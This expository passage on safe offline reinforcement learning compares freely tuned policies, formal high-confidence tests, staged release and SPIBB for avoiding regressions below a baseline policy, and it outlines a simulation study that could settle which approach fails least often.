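Defenders of testing accept approximate bounds because they need far less data than exact ones. The disaster example shows that approximate bounds can fail badly, but a user who knows that rare, severe outcomes are possible can choose the exact bound.

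Research on safe exploration has a similar gap between theory and practice. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) randomly draw many possible models of the environment and accept only policies that meet a safety limit in all of them. Their proof requires enough models for at least one to be close to the real environment. If one model in 10,000 is close enough, it takes about 30,000 draws to have a 95% chance of including one. They report that far fewer are enough in practice, and tested the approach in simulation and on real hardware.

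After a refusal, the engineer can also estimate how many more test returns the candidate would need to pass. If a few very large weights caused the refusal, they show which actions the old policy should try more often. A tuned learner would still return a policy from the same weak evidence.

Defenders of formal guarantees can also point out that tuning depends on many of the same assumptions. Tuning in a simulator assumes that it matches the real system, and relying on last month's trial assumes that next month will be similar. Vignola and colleagues note that nobody can certify a policy as safe without some assumptions about how the environment behaves. A guarantee at least makes its assumptions explicit. This argument is weaker against staged release, because a real trial of the new policy doesn't depend on old behaviour probabilities or on what the log covers.

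### The comparison that would settle the dispute

A fair comparison would give all three approaches the same logs and the same number of real trials. The first is to tune freely and choose the policy that looks best, the second is to test the chosen policy on separate data, and the third is to use SPIBB or a similar method. The researchers would then run each final policy in the true environment and report how often it was worse than the baseline, by how much, and how often the method left the baseline unchanged.

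Such a study is feasible in simulation. Distinguishing a 5% regression rate from a 10% rate takes about 435 independent logs per method. Repeating the study with a drifting environment or slightly wrong behaviour probabilities could show which method fails first.

Published experiments cover parts of this design. Laroche and colleagues compared SPIBB with unconstrained learning and a much weakened version of the 2015 test. But they chose the settings by performance in the true environment, and reported averages and the worst 1% of runs instead of the regression rate. Scholl and colleagues compared nine methods over 10,000 runs but left out the 2015 test because it had done poorly in earlier comparisons. Methods that lower uncertain value estimates had the best averages, while those that restrict the policy did better in the worst 1% of runs when data were scarce. Omi and colleagues tuned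 ten algorithms far more thoroughly, but none of those algorithms is guaranteed to perform at least as well as a baseline.

None of these experiments compares all three approaches with equal access to real trials. The most useful result would be how many trials tuning needs before tuned policies fall below the baseline no more often than formally tested ones. Most companies could skip the formal test if that number were around 100, but a clinic treating one patient at a time would still need it if the number were 10,000.
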